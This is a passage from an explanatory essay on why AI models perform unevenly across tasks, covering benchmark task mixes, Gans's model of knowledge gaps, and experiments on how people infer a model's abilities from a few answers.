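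However, some of these gaps are probably due to chance. Topics have 24 questions on average, and many have fewer than 20. A model that averaged 89%, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and was equally good at every topic would typically score between 70 and 75% on its lowest-scoring topic. Claude's 71% on clustering is therefore weak evidence of a real gap, even though two cheaper models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, got every clustering question right. GPT-5.4's low scores are harder to attribute to chance. Each of the two topics appears to have 19 questions, and a model with GPT-5.4's average would do that badly by chance on only about one such topic in 500.

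Gemini 3.1 Pro never scored below 89%, but the comparison may favour it because it wrote the questions and answers, which Claude Opus 4.6 then checked. Scores for smaller open models varied much more. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 88% on clustering but 16% on learning automata, below the 20% expected from guessing.

Bohacek and colleagues break scores down further, into thousands of concepts. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features, each with a label such as "coding syntax". For each concept, they average the model's results over all the questions, giving more weight to questions where the feature is more active:

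concept score = (m₁a₁ + m₂a₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here *m* is the model's mark on a question and *a* is the feature's activity. If a feature is twice as active on a question the model gets wrong as on one it gets right, and inactive on all other questions, the concept's score is one third.

The method picked out known weaknesses such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also found 314 concepts that never came up across ten benchmarks. Keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay was among the least covered concepts, while discussion of English Premier League football was among the most covered. A high average on these ten benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles roleplay.

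The evidence comes only from open models with about two to eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Many of the concepts also have little to do with the benchmarks. A language model classified between 5 and 35% of the concepts in Llama 3.1 8B as relevant to each benchmark. A low score on a concept can simply mean that the concept tends to appear in hard questions, so it is a reason to test the model further on that concept.

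### Why models are uneven

The best-known explanation is about spelling. Models read text as tokens, so "strawberry" may arrive as "str" and "awberry", and a model cannot count the Rs by looking at each letter in turn. A wiki entry on Karpathy's term gives this explanation and adds that further reasoning can get around the problem. The explanation is plausible for letter-counting mistakes, but it covers few other failures. For instance, it doesn't explain an exchange Metz describes, in which several chatbots told the software engineer Anuradha Weeraman to walk to a repair shop 50 metres away when the car needed to go there too.

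Weak visual perception is a better-supported cause. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* explains that to read a clock, a model has to find the hands, tell them apart, judge their positions and convert these into a time, and an early mistake can spoil every later step. In Humanity's First Exam, most wrong answers came from misread pictures, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on math, as we would expect if the errors start before the reasoning does. But weak perception accounts only for failures on tasks with pictures, and this explanation doesn't show why perception has lagged behind.

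Many researchers also attribute this unevenness to how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result, as with a math answer or code. Karpathy writes in his review of 2025, quoted in *Note (2025-12-20 06:31)* (2025), that models "spike" in ability near such tasks.

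Math and coding have improved especially fast, which fits this explanation, and METR's newest evaluations also found that models did worse on work that needs judgement. But automatic marking may not be the only reason, since companies care a great deal about coding and code is plentiful on the internet. Morris and colleagues say only that this kind of training may increase jaggedness. A proper test would be to train the same model with and without it and compare how the two versions perform across tasks.

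Chance decisions about training data may also affect which tasks a model does well. According to notes on Karpathy's views, much of the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 came from somebody at OpenAI adding a large number of chess games to the training data. This is an anecdote, but it would explain why some strengths seem arbitrary.

Some apparent strengths may be partly illusory because the model saw the test questions in training. Islam and colleagues checked for this by hiding one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to reproduce it exactly. Three leading models did this much more often on older benchmarks than on the new questions, which suggests that they had memorised some of the old ones. The researchers acknowledge that options sometimes follow a pattern that a model can guess, so this isn't proof. The Llama model that learned the Alice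 puzzle but failed the version with Alice and Bob is stronger evidence that training on test questions can raise a score without improving the skill being tested.

These explanations do not account for why a model that has learned one task so often fails at a similar one. According to The Yale Review, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever considers this the underlying problem and argues that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

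### Will it last?

There is a good case that jaggedness will fade. Metz reports that newer systems no longer have many of the flaws that people such as Karpathy described in 2024 and early 2025, and quotes the economist Alex Imas saying that "the valleys in the technology are closing." Gemini's score on visual puzzles rose from 41% to 75% in one generation. Some people also expect AI to take over AI research and then fix whatever it is still bad at.

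Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued the opposite in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*. Toner said that some work will stay hard to grade, such as business strategy or arranging a child's summer camps, and that other work depends on knowledge nobody can paste into a prompt. For example, a colleague who manages grant money relies on scattered university websites and outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask when something doesn't work. Toner also expects AI to lag in physical work and where people actively try to trick it. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to figures cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

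New tests also keep revealing weaknesses. When François Chollet released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, an average untrained person could solve all of its game-like puzzles, and the leading models mastered none. But people who design such tests look for tasks that models can't do, so the results show that weaknesses still exist, but not how often a user will encounter them.

The two sides are partly predicting different things. A model with z-scores of 2.9 and 0.1 is better than the average person at both tasks, yet its index is 1.4, nearly as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Models could stay jagged by this measure for years after reaching human level at their weakest task. Toner's view allows for this, since AI could still eventually beat people at most or all things.

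Individual weaknesses seem to disappear quickly, but the general causes of unevenness look more durable. Mollick points out in *The Shape of AI* that very hard math was famously beyond AI until recently and is now one of its greatest strengths. A user who has learned what one model does badly may have to relearn this for the next one.

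## Why an average can be wrong for a particular user

How much a model's weaknesses affect a user depends on how often the user's tasks involve them. A chatbot that misreads images is a minor problem for a press office but a serious one for an insurance office that processes scanned claim forms. A user's task mix, meaning the share of each kind of task they give the model, rarely matches the mix in a benchmark.

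Suppose a model makes mistakes in 2% of emails, 5% of spreadsheets and 20% of scanned forms. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives an average error rate of 9%. Each office can work out its own average from the same three rates:

| | Emails (2% wrong) | Spreadsheets (5% wrong) | Scanned forms (20% wrong) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 9.0% |
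| Claims office | 10% | 20% | 70% | 15.2% |
| Press office | 70% | 20% | 10% | 4.4% |

The claims office gets more than three times as many errors as the press office from the same model. For any user, the difference from the published average is:

user's error rate − benchmark's error rate = (u₁ − b₁)e₁ + (u₂ − b₂)e₂ + …

For each kind of task, *u* is its share of the user's work, *b* is its share of the benchmark and *e* is the model's error rate on it. The claims office's smaller shares of emails and spreadsheets lower its error rate by 0.47 and 0.67 points, but its larger share of forms adds 7.33 points, so its error rate is 6.2 points above the benchmark's.

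If the model were equally good at all three kinds of task, the difference would be zero for every mix of them. The average misleads a particular user only because the error rates differ between kinds of task, and they can differ even if the model does worst on the tasks that people also find hard.

A reweighted error rate can still be inaccurate. Suppose each of the three error rates came from 24 questions, about the average per topic in the machine-learning test by Islam and colleagues. The claims office's 15.2% depends mostly on one of those rates, so its margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the benchmark's average. The office's forms may also be more creased or crowded than those in the benchmark, and reweighting can't correct for that.

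### A different mix can change the ranking

Suppose a second model gets 9% of emails, 10% of spreadsheets and 11% of forms wrong. Its average error rate on the benchmark is 10%, slightly worse than the first model's. But its error rate for the claims office is 10.6%, so switching to it would cut that office's errors by about 30%. The press office should stay with the first model, because switching would more than double its error rate, to 9.4%.

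The same can happen with easy and hard questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard each question in 25 popular benchmarks is for models, and compares the results with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In ten of the benchmarks, the questions would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. The researchers also prove that this distance, when measured from the user's mix of difficulty instead of an even spread, limits how misleading a comparison of two models can be. If one model's lead over the other changes only gradually with difficulty, and is large enough under the user's mix, the benchmark will rank the two correctly.

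Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread of difficulty is only a neutral default, so a benchmark without one may still suit a particular user. Their method of estimating difficulty gives each model a single ability score, which implies that a stronger model does better at every level of difficulty. If that were exactly true, changing the mix of easy and hard questions could change the size of a lead but never reverse it. A reversal like the one in the claims office can happen only if the models have different strengths.

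A benchmark can also have no questions in some range of difficulty. A model could get much better or worse in that range without its score changing, and running the same questions more often would not reveal the change. Sun and colleagues tried to fill these gaps by rewriting questions to a chosen difficulty. Adding three new questions to each benchmark reduced the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21 to 39%.

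Errors differ in how much harm they do as well as in how often they occur. In the press office, scanned forms account for 2 of the 4.4 errors in every hundred tasks. If a mistake in a form does ten times as much harm as any other mistake, forms account for 89% of the harm. A plain average does not reflect this difference because it counts every question as equally valuable, as Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*.

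Haupt and colleagues are concerned that a benchmark's weights influence what AI companies improve next. In their model, a question should count for more if society values the skill, if companies can improve it cheaply, and if its results vary little by chance. They applied these criteria to a standard set of benchmark questions, using a survey of 1,500 workers about the tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. The questions rarely involved those kinds of work, and math questions met the criteria especially poorly. Haupt and colleagues stress that workers' wishes leave out the interests of others, such as consumers and students. Someone choosing a model can ignore how cheaply a company could improve a skill, and multiply the model's error rate on each type of task by that type's share of the user's tasks and by the harm an error would cause.

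### Known points and the gaps between them

The examples so far take the three error rates as given. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (January 2026), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, offers a model of why such rates differ. The model leads to the stronger claim that users typically encounter more errors than some kinds of average suggest.

Imagine all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks next to each other. Each task has a number as its right answer. Neighbouring tasks have similar answers, and the answers drift apart at random as the distance grows. (Technically they follow Brownian motion, so the difference between two answers has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks.)

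The AI system has the right answer only at certain points, scattered at random along the line. Their density, λ (lambda), is the average number of points per unit of length, so the average gap between neighbouring points is 1/λ. For a task inside a gap, the system's best estimate lies on a straight line between the answers at either end. Someone who knows the temperature at 8 a.m. and at noon can estimate the temperature in between the same way, with more confidence at 8:15 than at 10.

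In a gap of length *X*, at a distance *d* from one end, the expected squared error of the guess is:

error = d(X − d) / X

This is zero at the known points and peaks at *X*/4 in the middle of the gap. Its average over the gap is *X*/6. Long gaps are therefore worse than short ones, both on average and at their worst point.

### The inspection paradox

Gans gives the example of a bridge whose pylons stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But short spans make up only 20% of the distance a person walks, and long spans make up 80%, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who feels safe only if that average is below 6 metres should stay off the bridge, even though the engineer's figure is below 6.

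Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It is also why passengers who arrive at random times tend to wait a long time for irregular buses, since more of them arrive during the long gaps.

A random task is likewise more likely to fall in a long gap. The average gap around a random task is the mean of *X*² divided by the mean of *X*. When the known points are scattered at random, the mean of *X*² is 2/λ², so this average is 2/λ, twice the length of the average gap. Dividing by 6 gives the expected error:

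for a random task: (2/λ) / 6 = 1/(3λ)

counting every gap equally: (1/λ) / 6 = 1/(6λ)

A test that gave each gap the same weight would therefore report half the error that users meet. In general, users meet 1 + CV² times the reported error, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. This factor rises as the gaps become more irregular, from 1 for evenly spaced points to 1.36 for the bridge and 2 for points scattered at random.

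### Using a model without seeing the gaps

To find out when a system is worth using, Gans sets the value of doing without it at zero and the value of using it at:

value = 1 − error / q

A perfect answer is worth 1. The tolerance *q* is the error at which using the system is no better than doing without it. It is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to catch.

A user who can't see the gaps has to decide whether to use the system for everything or for nothing. The expected error is 1/(3λ), so the system is worth using if:

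q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone who relied on a test that counts gaps equally would set the threshold too low, at 1/(6λ). With one known point per unit of length (λ = 1) and a tolerance of 0.25, the predicted error is 0.167 and the predicted value per task is +0.33, but the actual figures are 0.333 and −0.33. Gans uses this to explain why managers might adopt a system because of its benchmark results while the workers who use it every day find that it wastes their time.

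A user who can see the gaps has a third choice: using the system only where the expected error is below the tolerance. In the same example, the system is good enough throughout any gap shorter than 1, but in a gap of length 2 it is good enough only for tasks within 0.29 of a known point. By Gans's formulas, this user would give the system about half of all tasks and gain 0.26 per task on average, counting the tasks held back as zero. A user who can't see the gaps would be better off not using the same system at all. The claims office could do something similar by keeping the scanned forms for its staff, and the model's error rate on the remaining emails and spreadsheets would be 4%.

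Real users have to find the gaps by trial. Gans argues that this is quick in a narrow, repetitive workflow, where one result is strong evidence about the next task, and slow for open-ended work. People who give a system only the tasks they already trust it with also won't discover that a new version has become good at others.

### More training shrinks the gaps but leaves them uneven

In this model, more training means more known points. Doubling the pylons on the bridge shortens the 2- and 8-metre spans to 1 and 4 metres. The engineer's average falls from 5 to 2.5 metres and the walker's from 6.8 to 3.4, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on long spans, and the ratio between the averages is still 1.36. With randomly scattered points, doubling λ halves both errors, but the average error users meet is still twice the average across gaps.

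Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve, but his own formulas make that explanation less convincing. If the tolerance stays at 0.25, the share of tasks with an expected error above it falls from about 50% to 22% when the number of known points doubles, and to 4% when it doubles again. The unevenness stays the same only relative to a shrinking average. Failures would remain common only if people moved to tasks where they tolerate less error, or if the new training did little for the weakest areas.

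Where a company adds knowledge to a model matters a great deal, just as it matters where an engineer adds a pylon to a bridge. If a bridge has spans of 2 and 8 metres, the walker's average, which weights each span by its length, is 6.8 metres. A pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span makes spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the walker's average falls to 3.6. A pylon in the middle of the 2-metre span makes spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the walker's average falls only to 6.6. An engineer who counts spans equally gets an average of 3.3 metres either way. A company trying to improve a score like the engineer's would have no reason to fix the worst gaps first.

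### Do real benchmarks count gaps or tasks?

The factor of two applies only to a benchmark that counts each gap once. If a benchmark's questions are instead a random sample of users' tasks, they fall in long gaps as often as those tasks do, so the expected error is the same 1/(3λ). Gans acknowledges that sampling tasks evenly along the line has this effect.

He sees many real benchmarks as closer to counting gaps. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older sets of language tests, give every test about the same weight, regardless of how often people need each skill. BIG-bench does the same with 204 tasks. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, comes closer to sampling tasks as users do.

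Giving each subject equal weight is different from giving each gap equal weight. A gap lies between two neighbouring things that a system has learned, and a subject such as law would contain many gaps. Benchmark designers don't know where the gaps are, and each system has different ones, so a fixed set of questions could hardly count them equally for every model. If designers choose questions without regard to the gaps, the questions will fall in each gap in proportion to its length, as users' questions do. Gans's survey of benchmarks does not show that any of them is too optimistic by a factor of two.

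Gans's model is also much simpler than real use. Most benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong, while the model measures how far a number is from the correct one. Real tasks also differ in many ways at once, so they can't be placed along a single line. Gans shows that with more dimensions, random tasks still fall more often in large empty regions, but the factor of two need not hold.

Leaked questions are a more plausible reason for a benchmark score to be too optimistic. If the system saw the benchmark in training, it would be tested on known points, where the error is zero. Other benchmarks underestimate reliability in ordinary use because their authors look for weak spots. For example, TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed around common misconceptions, and Google DeepMind kept a prompt in Humanity's First Exam only if at least one model had got it wrong.

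There is much better evidence that benchmarks have an unusual task mix. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, matched examples from 43 benchmarks for agents to the occupations in a US government database. Most of the examples fell under computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Some other fields that rely heavily on computers hardly appeared:

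| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which together make up less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Wang and colleagues think this is because benchmark authors prefer tasks that are easy to describe and mark.

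A language model did the matching and agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on a sample. However, employment is only a rough guide to what people use AI for. If programmers use agents far more than managers do, a benchmark full of programming tasks may match current use better than these figures suggest, though it would still be a poor guide for a law firm.

### From gaps to task mix

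The January model is a special case of the reweighting formula in which each gap is a separate kind of task. If there are *n* gaps, each makes up 1/*n* of the benchmark, but its share of the user's tasks is proportional to its length. The error in a gap is also proportional to its length, so the gaps with more error make up a larger share of the user's tasks, and the user's error rate can never be lower than the benchmark's.

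This assumes that tasks arrive evenly along the line, wherever the known points are. But companies have good reason to collect training data on the tasks their customers bring most often. The most popular tasks would then lie in the shortest gaps, so a typical user could do better than an average that counts every gap equally.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the retitled version in the working-paper series of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), allows for both possibilities. It now starts from the difference between a benchmark's mix of tasks and each organisation's own mix. The abstract no longer mentions scattered points or the inspection paradox. According to this version, losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

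Taken literally, that condition is slightly too strict. An office with 50% emails, 10% spreadsheets and 40% scanned forms has an error rate of 9.5%, above the benchmark's 9%, even though its most common task is the one the model does best. The comparison depends on the whole sum in the reweighting formula. The user's error rate is higher than the benchmark's if the difference between the user's share and the benchmark's share of each kind of task is positively correlated with the error rate on that kind of task.

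Much of the January argument remains after this change. Gans still treats the difference between benchmark performance and performance in use as a predictable result of which tasks people bring, and still applies this to decisions about when to adopt a system, which weaknesses to fix and when to verify its output. The January version already proposed using data from usage logs to reweight scores by task category. In the new version, Gans also considers whether an organisation should audit its own mix of tasks before committing to a system, and asks providers to publish results by task category so that organisations can reweight the scores themselves.

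The new version drops the prediction that users will generally do worse than the benchmark, which had little evidence behind it, and gives a condition that an organisation can check. Suppose both offices in the first example break even at an error rate of 10%. The published average of 9% would lead both to adopt the model, and the claims office would be worse off. If the developer had published the three separate error rates, the claims office could have foreseen this by counting its emails, spreadsheets and forms for a week.

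## How people infer what a model can do

Most users don't know a model's error rate for each kind of task, so they try it on a few tasks and guess from the results how it will do on everything else. People constantly judge each other's abilities this way, and they tend to do the same with models.

### What one answer reveals about a person

Someone who can do long division can surely add, and someone who can't add probably can't prepare a tax return. Both conclusions assume that tasks have the same order of difficulty for everyone, and that people differ only in how difficult a task they can do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this the ability model. The model assigns each person a single level of ability within a field and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Most modern standardized tests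 use statistical models of this kind to score students.

In the ability model, surprising results count for more than expected ones. Suppose a new colleague is equally likely to be strong or weak at math. A strong colleague solves 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak one solves 80% and 20%. By Bayes' rule, a single result changes the estimates like this:

| Result | Chance that the colleague is strong | Chance of solving the next hard problem |
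|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 45% |
| Solves a hard problem | 78% | 59% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 48% |
| Fails a hard problem | 27% | 34% |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 25% |

People lower their estimate of a model's ability most when it fails an easy problem, because strong colleagues almost never do. Solving an easy problem barely changes the estimate, because nearly everyone can solve one.

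A person who fails an easy problem will usually fail harder ones too, but this inference doesn't work for a model whose failures don't follow human difficulty. Suppose a model solves 82% of the problems people find easy and 82% of the ones they find hard. Failing an easy problem is then no stronger evidence of poor ability than failing a hard one. Someone who saw the model make one addition mistake and lowered their estimate of its success on hard problems to 25% would be giving up on a model that solves 82% of them.

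Dreyfuss and Raux use the term human projection for the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for an AI. They write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty = λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the AI)

The weight λ (lambda) ranges from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). If people fail a problem 90% of the time and the AI fails it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5 will expect the AI to fail it 55% of the time.

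Users can't easily look up how hard a task is for an AI. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that researchers can partly predict, from a model's internal activity before it starts to answer, whether it will succeed. This measure of difficulty is specific to each model and differs systematically from human judgements. Chatbot users can't see that activity, so they have to judge difficulty in some other way.

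### Predicting ChatGPT on 414 math problems

To measure projection, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international math test for schools. They defined each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. They gave the same problems to the version of ChatGPT available in August 2023, which ran GPT-3.5. The adults got 67% of the answers right on average, and ChatGPT got 82%. ChatGPT did about equally well on problems that nearly all the adults solved and on problems that most of them failed.

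In the main experiment, 911 participants each worked through ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Another 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each one. Both groups could earn a small bonus for accurate estimates.

Participants' average estimate of ChatGPT's success rate was 80%, almost exactly right. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their estimates fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, while ChatGPT's actual success rate stayed roughly level.

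As difficulty increased, participants' estimates for ChatGPT fell only half as steeply as their estimates for people. One explanation is that participants only partly assumed that what is hard for people is also hard for ChatGPT. However, among the tenth of participants with the highest opinion of human test-takers, estimates for people fell at nearly the same rate as the estimates for ChatGPT. Many participants may therefore have treated ChatGPT as a person who is very good at math.

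That would also fit an earlier experiment in which participants answered questions alongside either a person or an AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly and Smyth, 2023) found that people expected the AI to do better on average than other people, with less variation across types of problem. The second expectation is wrong for a jagged model, whose performance varies more across types of problem than a person's does.

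Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how seeing a single result changes people's estimates. About 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one of the hardest problems, saw whether it had solved a different problem, and then estimated again. Based on the fitted slopes, a success on a very hard problem raised the estimate about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

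The result for successes could also be explained by similarity. Participants were always predicting the outcome on a hard problem, and they may have given more weight to a success on another hard problem simply because they expected similar tasks to turn out alike. The result for failures is smaller but more convincing, because failures on easy problems lowered predictions more than failures on hard ones, whereas similarity should have had the opposite effect.

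### The human generalization function

People also generalize from one subject to another, where questions have no single order of difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the rule people follow as a "human generalization function", which maps a question and the model's answer to a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

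To measure how people infer what a model can do, researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. The tasks came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because models did poorly on them. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey never named the model.

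When pairs of questions were chosen at random, people usually didn't change their estimate. Few people would expect a model to be better at arithmetic because it can answer a question about a TV sitcom. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that were likely to change someone's estimate, and used more of those as the survey went on.

BERT learned to predict fairly well which pairs of questions changed people's beliefs. Given one pair that had changed people's minds and one that hadn't, it picked out the first about 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4 and 60% for a simple formula that used only whether the model's answer was right. People's generalizations are therefore consistent enough to predict from the text of the questions. BERT also predicted that people were more likely to change their beliefs after a wrong answer (46% on average)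 than after a right one (32%).

Some of these generalizations misled people. After a model correctly worked out which position a soccer player called Claire ended up in after several swaps, people were more confident about a nearly identical question, but Llama 2 70B, one of the models in the study, got it wrong. Llama 2 70B also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

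Researchers may make the same mistake when they use language models in place of human subjects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that if a model's answers resemble people's in one study, researchers may expect the resemblance to carry over to related tasks, as it would between people.

### A better model can do worse in use

In the reweighting formula from the previous section, a user's task mix stays the same whichever model the user picks. In practice, people give a model the tasks they think it can do, so the mix depends on the model. Vafa and colleagues account for this by defining accuracy in use as:

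accuracy in use = h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + …

For each question, *t* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *h* is that question's share of everything the user asks this particular model.

Two hypothetical models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Because the second model can answer every question the first can, no benchmark with a fixed set of questions could rank it lower.

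A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic, so all the answers they get are right. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus reasonably concludes that it can do all of math. If that user gives it equal numbers of problems from all three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

Vafa and colleagues prove that for any two models where one answers everything the other can, some way of choosing questions would make the better model look worse, as long as neither gets every question right or every question wrong. The proof doesn't show whether people choose questions that way, which has to be tested by experiment.

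Accuracy in use also leaves out the work that people do themselves. With ten questions in each subject, the second model gives 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. The first gives ten right answers and leaves the user to do the other 20 questions. The second model is still the better choice if a wrong answer harms the user less than a right answer helps, but the first is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

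The researchers then looked for this effect in eight real models, from small ones such as Alpaca 7B up to GPT-4. They used BERT to estimate how confident people would be about each question after seeing one other answer, and scored each question as follows:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's confidence, and α (alpha) is the weight on wrong answers. They divided the total by the highest possible total. An α of 1 corresponds to someone who will use a model when at least 50% sure it is right, and an α of 99 corresponds to someone who needs to be 99% sure.

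| Model | Score at 50% | Score at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first among the models when mistakes did little harm and last when they did great harm. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, leading them to use the models where they shouldn't.

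The change in order is weaker evidence than it seems about how the models compare when mistakes are serious. At the 99% setting, all eight models score within 0.013 of each other, and the scores come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could easily be due to chance. The score at that setting also depends almost entirely on how much people doubted, on average, that the model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. The number of those questions hardly affects the score, so GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes.

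We should also expect people to have some extra confidence in GPT-4's mistakes. People have more reason to trust a model that is right more often, and they will trust its mistakes too unless they can recognize them. The scores at 99% suggest that they can't, but don't show that better models do more harm in use. All eight models also date from around 2023, when most people had little experience with chatbots.

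### Handing over everything or nothing

Human projection, the assumption that tasks harder for people are also harder for AI, can lead people to use a model too much or too little. Suppose an office has easy and hard tasks and can give each kind to its staff or to an AI. If managers who make this assumption see the AI beat the staff at hard tasks, they will infer that it is also better at easy ones and give it both. If they see it do worse than the staff at easy tasks, they will infer that it is also worse at hard ones and give it neither.

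Dreyfuss and Raux prove that under complete projection, giving the AI only one kind of task is never a stable choice, even when it is the best one. Not using the AI at all is always stable, because managers then see no results that could change their minds.

They tested this with 117 participants and two sets of math problems:

| | People's success rate | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | 78% | 66% |
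| High-school problems | 23% | 66% |

The best plan was to give the high-school problems to the AI and the grade-school ones to people. Participants first made 60 practice decisions, learning after each one whether the person or AI they had picked had succeeded. They then decided who would do ten more problems of each kind. For half of the participants, the AI was called Morgan and had a human-like logo, and its sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the others, the AI was a "black box" that the instructions described without reference to a person.

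The human-like presentation raised the share of participants who gave everything to the AI from 15% to 34% and lowered the share who chose the best plan from 73% to 55%. Dreyfuss and Raux take this as evidence that human-like features strengthen projection. Those features also raised people's general expectations of the AI, but the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers controlled for this.

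Luck could explain much of the 15%. Someone who gave 15 grade-school problems to people and 15 to the AI during practice would see the AI do better about one time in six, even though it was actually worse. The gap between the two groups is better evidence of projection, although its margin of error is about 15 points. In a first, larger sample of 309 people, participants also gave everything to the AI less often when it was a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that these participants had misjudged which set was harder, so they labelled the sets by school level for the second sample.

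The mistake also had only a small effect on the score. On the final 20 problems, the best plan would get 14.4 right on average, giving everything to the AI would get 13.2, and giving everything to people would get 10.1. With these success rates, never using the AI loses more than three times as many correct answers as always using it.

Projection can also lead people to adopt a technology too late and then, as it improves, to use it too much. Suppose an earlier AI solves 30% of both the grade-school and the high-school problems. It already beats people on the high-school problems, but anyone who sees it fail most of the grade-school ones will probably reject it for both. Once it solves 66%, the same person may use it for both, including the grade-school problems that people still do better. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this pattern from their model and didn't test it in an experiment.

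### Odd mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux found clearer evidence of under-use with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that people have checked. When it makes a mistake, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

Some of these misunderstandings seem more reasonable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is useless, but the mistake is understandable. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless, but a person would hardly ever misread the question that way. The researchers collected pairs of real errors like these, in which parents had rated both answers as equally useless but one misunderstanding as much more reasonable.

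They then showed five conversations to each of 905 parents and expectant parents. The first three answers were good and the last two were useless. For half of the participants, the useless answers came from reasonable misunderstandings, and for the other half they came from odd ones. The odd errors lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a list of parenting articles. After reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after odd ones.

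Few people in either group went on to use Dewey. Over the next three weeks, about 15 people (3.3%) used it after reasonable errors and about 6 (1.3%) after odd ones. The difference is barely statistically significant.

Most of Dewey's answers get high ratings for usefulness, so the parents who left because of an odd error probably gave up a good source of advice. An odd error from a person would suggest carelessness or ignorance. But Dewey chooses its answers by a measure of textual similarity that differs from people's sense of similarity, so the oddness of an error is much weaker evidence about its other answers.

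Raux has suggested that developers could train models to avoid the errors that damage trust most, instead of only maximizing the share of good answers (Zaino, 2025, *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*). This might keep more people using a good chatbot, but users would miss more errors if training replaced odd ones with plausible ones without making errors rarer. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice on baby food, for example, notices the error at once.

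### Is projection a mistake?

A user who knows little about a model needs some initial guide to what it can do, and how hard a task is for people is a familiar one. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this projection irrational. Someone who learned about each task separately would avoid its errors but might take much longer to find out what the model is good for. Which approach is better depends on how closely the tasks that are hard for the model match those that are hard for people.

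How well human difficulty predicts a model's success varies a great deal. The software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons are generally harder for models when they take people longer, so projecting human difficulty onto models gives roughly the right answer. Human difficulty did not predict ChatGPT's success on the 414 math problems. On Humanity's First Exam, the skills that people find hardest tend to be the easiest for models, so projection would do worse than ignoring difficulty.

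### When easy mistakes hardly mattered

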